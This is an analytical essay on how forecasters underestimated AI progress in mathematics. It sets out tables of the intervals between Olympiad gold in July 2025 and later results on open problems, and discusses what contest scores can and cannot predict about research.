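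In October 2026, the writer Benjamin Todd reviewed eighteen months of AI forecasts in *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*. Todd had been more optimistic than most, but had expected models to score only 32 per cent on FrontierMath by the end of 2026. They reached 94 per cent by September, though some of that jump may have come from Epoch AI's corrections to the problems in June. Todd found that superforecasters, people with a record of accurate predictions, underestimated progress more than AI experts did.

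### The actual intervals

OpenAI announced its Olympiad gold on 19 July 2025 (Willison, 2025, *OpenAI's gold medal performance on the International Math Olympiad*). The table counts from that date.

| Result | Date | Months after Olympiad gold |
|---|---|---|
| Aletheia solves Erdős Problem 1051, the first mildly interesting one | December 2025 | 5 |
| An OpenAI model disproves the unit distance conjecture | May 2026 | 10 |
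| OpenAI's proof about the Navier–Stokes equations | September 2026 | 14 |
| Alpöge and Claude prove the Riemann hypothesis | November 2026 | 16 |

The next table compares the forecast gaps with the real one.

| Forecast | Contest milestone | Open-problem milestone | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI Impacts, 2016 | Putnam, 2051 | Theorems for top journals, 2066 | 15 years |
| AI Impacts, 2023 | Putnam, by 2033 | A long-unsolved problem, 2050 | At least 17 years |
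| Metaculus | Olympiad gold, October 2026 | A Millennium problem, July 2031 | 4 years 9 months |
| What happened | Olympiad gold, July 2025 | A Millennium problem, September 2026 | 1 year 2 months |

Metaculus users expected a gap four times as long as the real one, and the researchers surveyed in 2023 expected one at least fourteen times as long.

The choice of starting point also matters. The surveys asked about matching the best contestants, and a perfect Olympiad score is closer to that than a gold medal alone. AI first achieved a perfect score in July 2026, two months after it disproved the unit distance conjecture and four months before the Riemann hypothesis result.

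### Who was right in July 2025

In July 2025, optimists inferred from the gold medals that models able to think for longer would soon do research, and they were right about the main events. Language models solved minor open problems within five months and a well-known one within ten. Alexander Wei's progression of solving times also held up. Its pace implied that between July and November 2026, AI would handle problems that take an expert a month. In the second round of First Proof, earlier that summer, one system solved a problem of about that length. But every system failed on another problem that had taken a mathematician much less time, so the progression predicted the date better than it predicted which problems AI would solve.

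*The Shape of Math To Come* (October 2025) suggested that the step from school contests to research might require only many times more sustained reasoning. That suggestion has held up so far. It also suggested that leading AI systems might stop entering the Olympiad in 2026 because it would be trivially easy. Companies still entered, and some had perfect scores.

Emily Riehl found that chatbots wrote fluent research arguments with hidden errors, and this remained typical for about half a year. In February 2026, Scientific American quoted Litt on the first round of First Proof, where models solved some problems while "generating a huge amount of garbage". By that summer, referees were passing AI proofs written in prose for most of the second round's problems.

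Epoch AI had argued that contest medals won by grinding were weak evidence about whether AI could solve problems that need a new concept. This described the models well, since mathematicians have yet to find a new concept in the AI proofs they understand. But it was a poor basis for a forecast, because several problems that experts thought needed new concepts turned out not to need them.

Litt's forecasts are the easiest to score because he gave numbers. He had bet the AI researcher Tamay Besiroglu, at 3 to 1 odds, that by early 2030 AI would not be able to repeatedly produce papers good enough for the *Annals of Mathematics*, the field's leading journal, without human help and for about $100,000 each. In the early 2026 interview he still put his chance of losing at about 25 per cent, or a little more. The results in OpenAI's October release cost perhaps $1,000 to $11,000 each, including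 failures, and most of the proofs came from a single prompt. If referees judge enough of those papers worthy of the *Annals*, Litt will have lost the bet more than three years before its deadline.

In the same interview, Litt gave the Riemann hypothesis a 15 per cent chance of being solved by anyone within ten years, and predicted that AI working autonomously would solve none of the Millennium problems in that time. Spread evenly, his estimate gives about 1 per cent for the months before November 2026. He assumed that a proof would need objects and theories that did not yet exist, but number theorists who have looked at Alpöge's proof think it uses mostly existing theory. He also said the M23 problem, about polynomials with a particular symmetry group, would be solved if the US government spent a large part of its mathematics budget on it. A small team working with AI solved it that August.

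Litt correctly expected AI to settle "mildly interesting" conjectures within a year, and thought it might already have done so. He was also broadly right about the order of results, expecting short, self-contained ones first. But he misjudged the gap between Olympiad problems and serious research, which he thought was larger than other people did.

### One sequence with a common cause

These intervals don't justify a rule such as "famous conjectures fall about a year after Olympiad gold". Several companies reached the same milestones, but they used similar methods at about the same time, so they count as one observation, while Szegedy had two observations. Earlier theorem provers also progressed in a different order, since EQP settled the Robbins problem when provers could not do a first algebra course.

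Contest skill may also have contributed little to the later results. Yang-Hui He attributes the recent leap in AI's reasoning to several developments that matured together. Companies trained models by reinforcement learning on answers that a program such as Lean can check, whereas earlier training had relied on human ratings. They let models use far more computing on each question, and they ran teams of agents that check each other's work and call outside software. All of these would raise Olympiad scores and also help with open problems, so the scores could predict progress on open problems without contest skill causing it.

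Contest results are still useful for forecasting research progress, provided that companies don't train systems only for contests. Such training could raise a system's score without making it any better at research. AlphaProof is the closest example, because it practised on variations of the 2024 problems during the contest. Its silver medal came more than sixteen months before Aletheia's Erdős solutions, while general language models won gold less than five months before them. The longer gap only suggests that contest training makes a medal less predictive, since silver is also a lower score than gold.

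To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to test systems with similar computing budgets but different contest scores on the same open problems. That is no longer possible with the leading models, because several of them get full marks at the Olympiad.

The record of successes is selective as well. *The Gold Rush in AI4Math* (2026), a survey of papers up to August 2026, lists the fifty oldest open problems that AI helped to resolve. It includes only problems with a reported full resolution, so the list excludes failures. The oldest entry is the Ramanujan–Nagell theorem, proposed in 1913, which Trygve Nagell had already proved in the 1940s.

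Unreported failures distort any estimate of the success rate, but they do not affect the intervals in the table, because they do not change the date of a first success. The intervals also have a selection problem. The Riemann hypothesis, for example, is in the table only because somebody proved it. Six Millennium problems were open in July 2025, and the intervals for four of them are still unknown because they have not been fully solved: the Hodge conjecture, the Birch and Swinnerton-Dyer conjecture, P versus NP and the Yang–Mills problem, although OpenAI has proved the existence half of Yang–Mills.

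### Using the medal well and badly

In July 2025, the gold medals were good evidence about whether AI would solve any open problems. They were weaker evidence about how soon, because a single score gives no rate of progress. Wei and Szegedy, whose forecasts came closest on timing, both extrapolated from a series of earlier results. The medals gave almost no information about how many problems AI would solve.

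A forecaster could have used the result well by treating it as one piece of evidence and updating an earlier estimate. Christiano's planned change from 25 to 40 per cent doubles the odds, from 1:3 to 2:3. Doubling the odds that AI would solve a Millennium problem by the end of 2029 would have raised the first Manifold market's estimate from 31 to 47 per cent and the second's from 55 to 71. Both changes are in the right direction, since the Navier–Stokes proof came in September 2026. But the starting estimate mattered more than the Olympiad result did, because the two markets' odds already differed by a factor of 2.7 before anyone had won a medal.

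The winning systems' Olympiad score would have been a bad forecast of success on open problems. They solved five problems out of six, and at that rate an AI system given the 700 Erdős problems then listed as open would solve 583. Aletheia tried all 700 that December and found five new solutions, counting partial ones. Even if it had a five-in-six chance of solving each problem within its reach, fewer than 1 per cent of the list can have been within its reach. To predict the number of solutions, a forecaster needed to know the share of problems within reach, and could have estimated it only by trying a sample of them.
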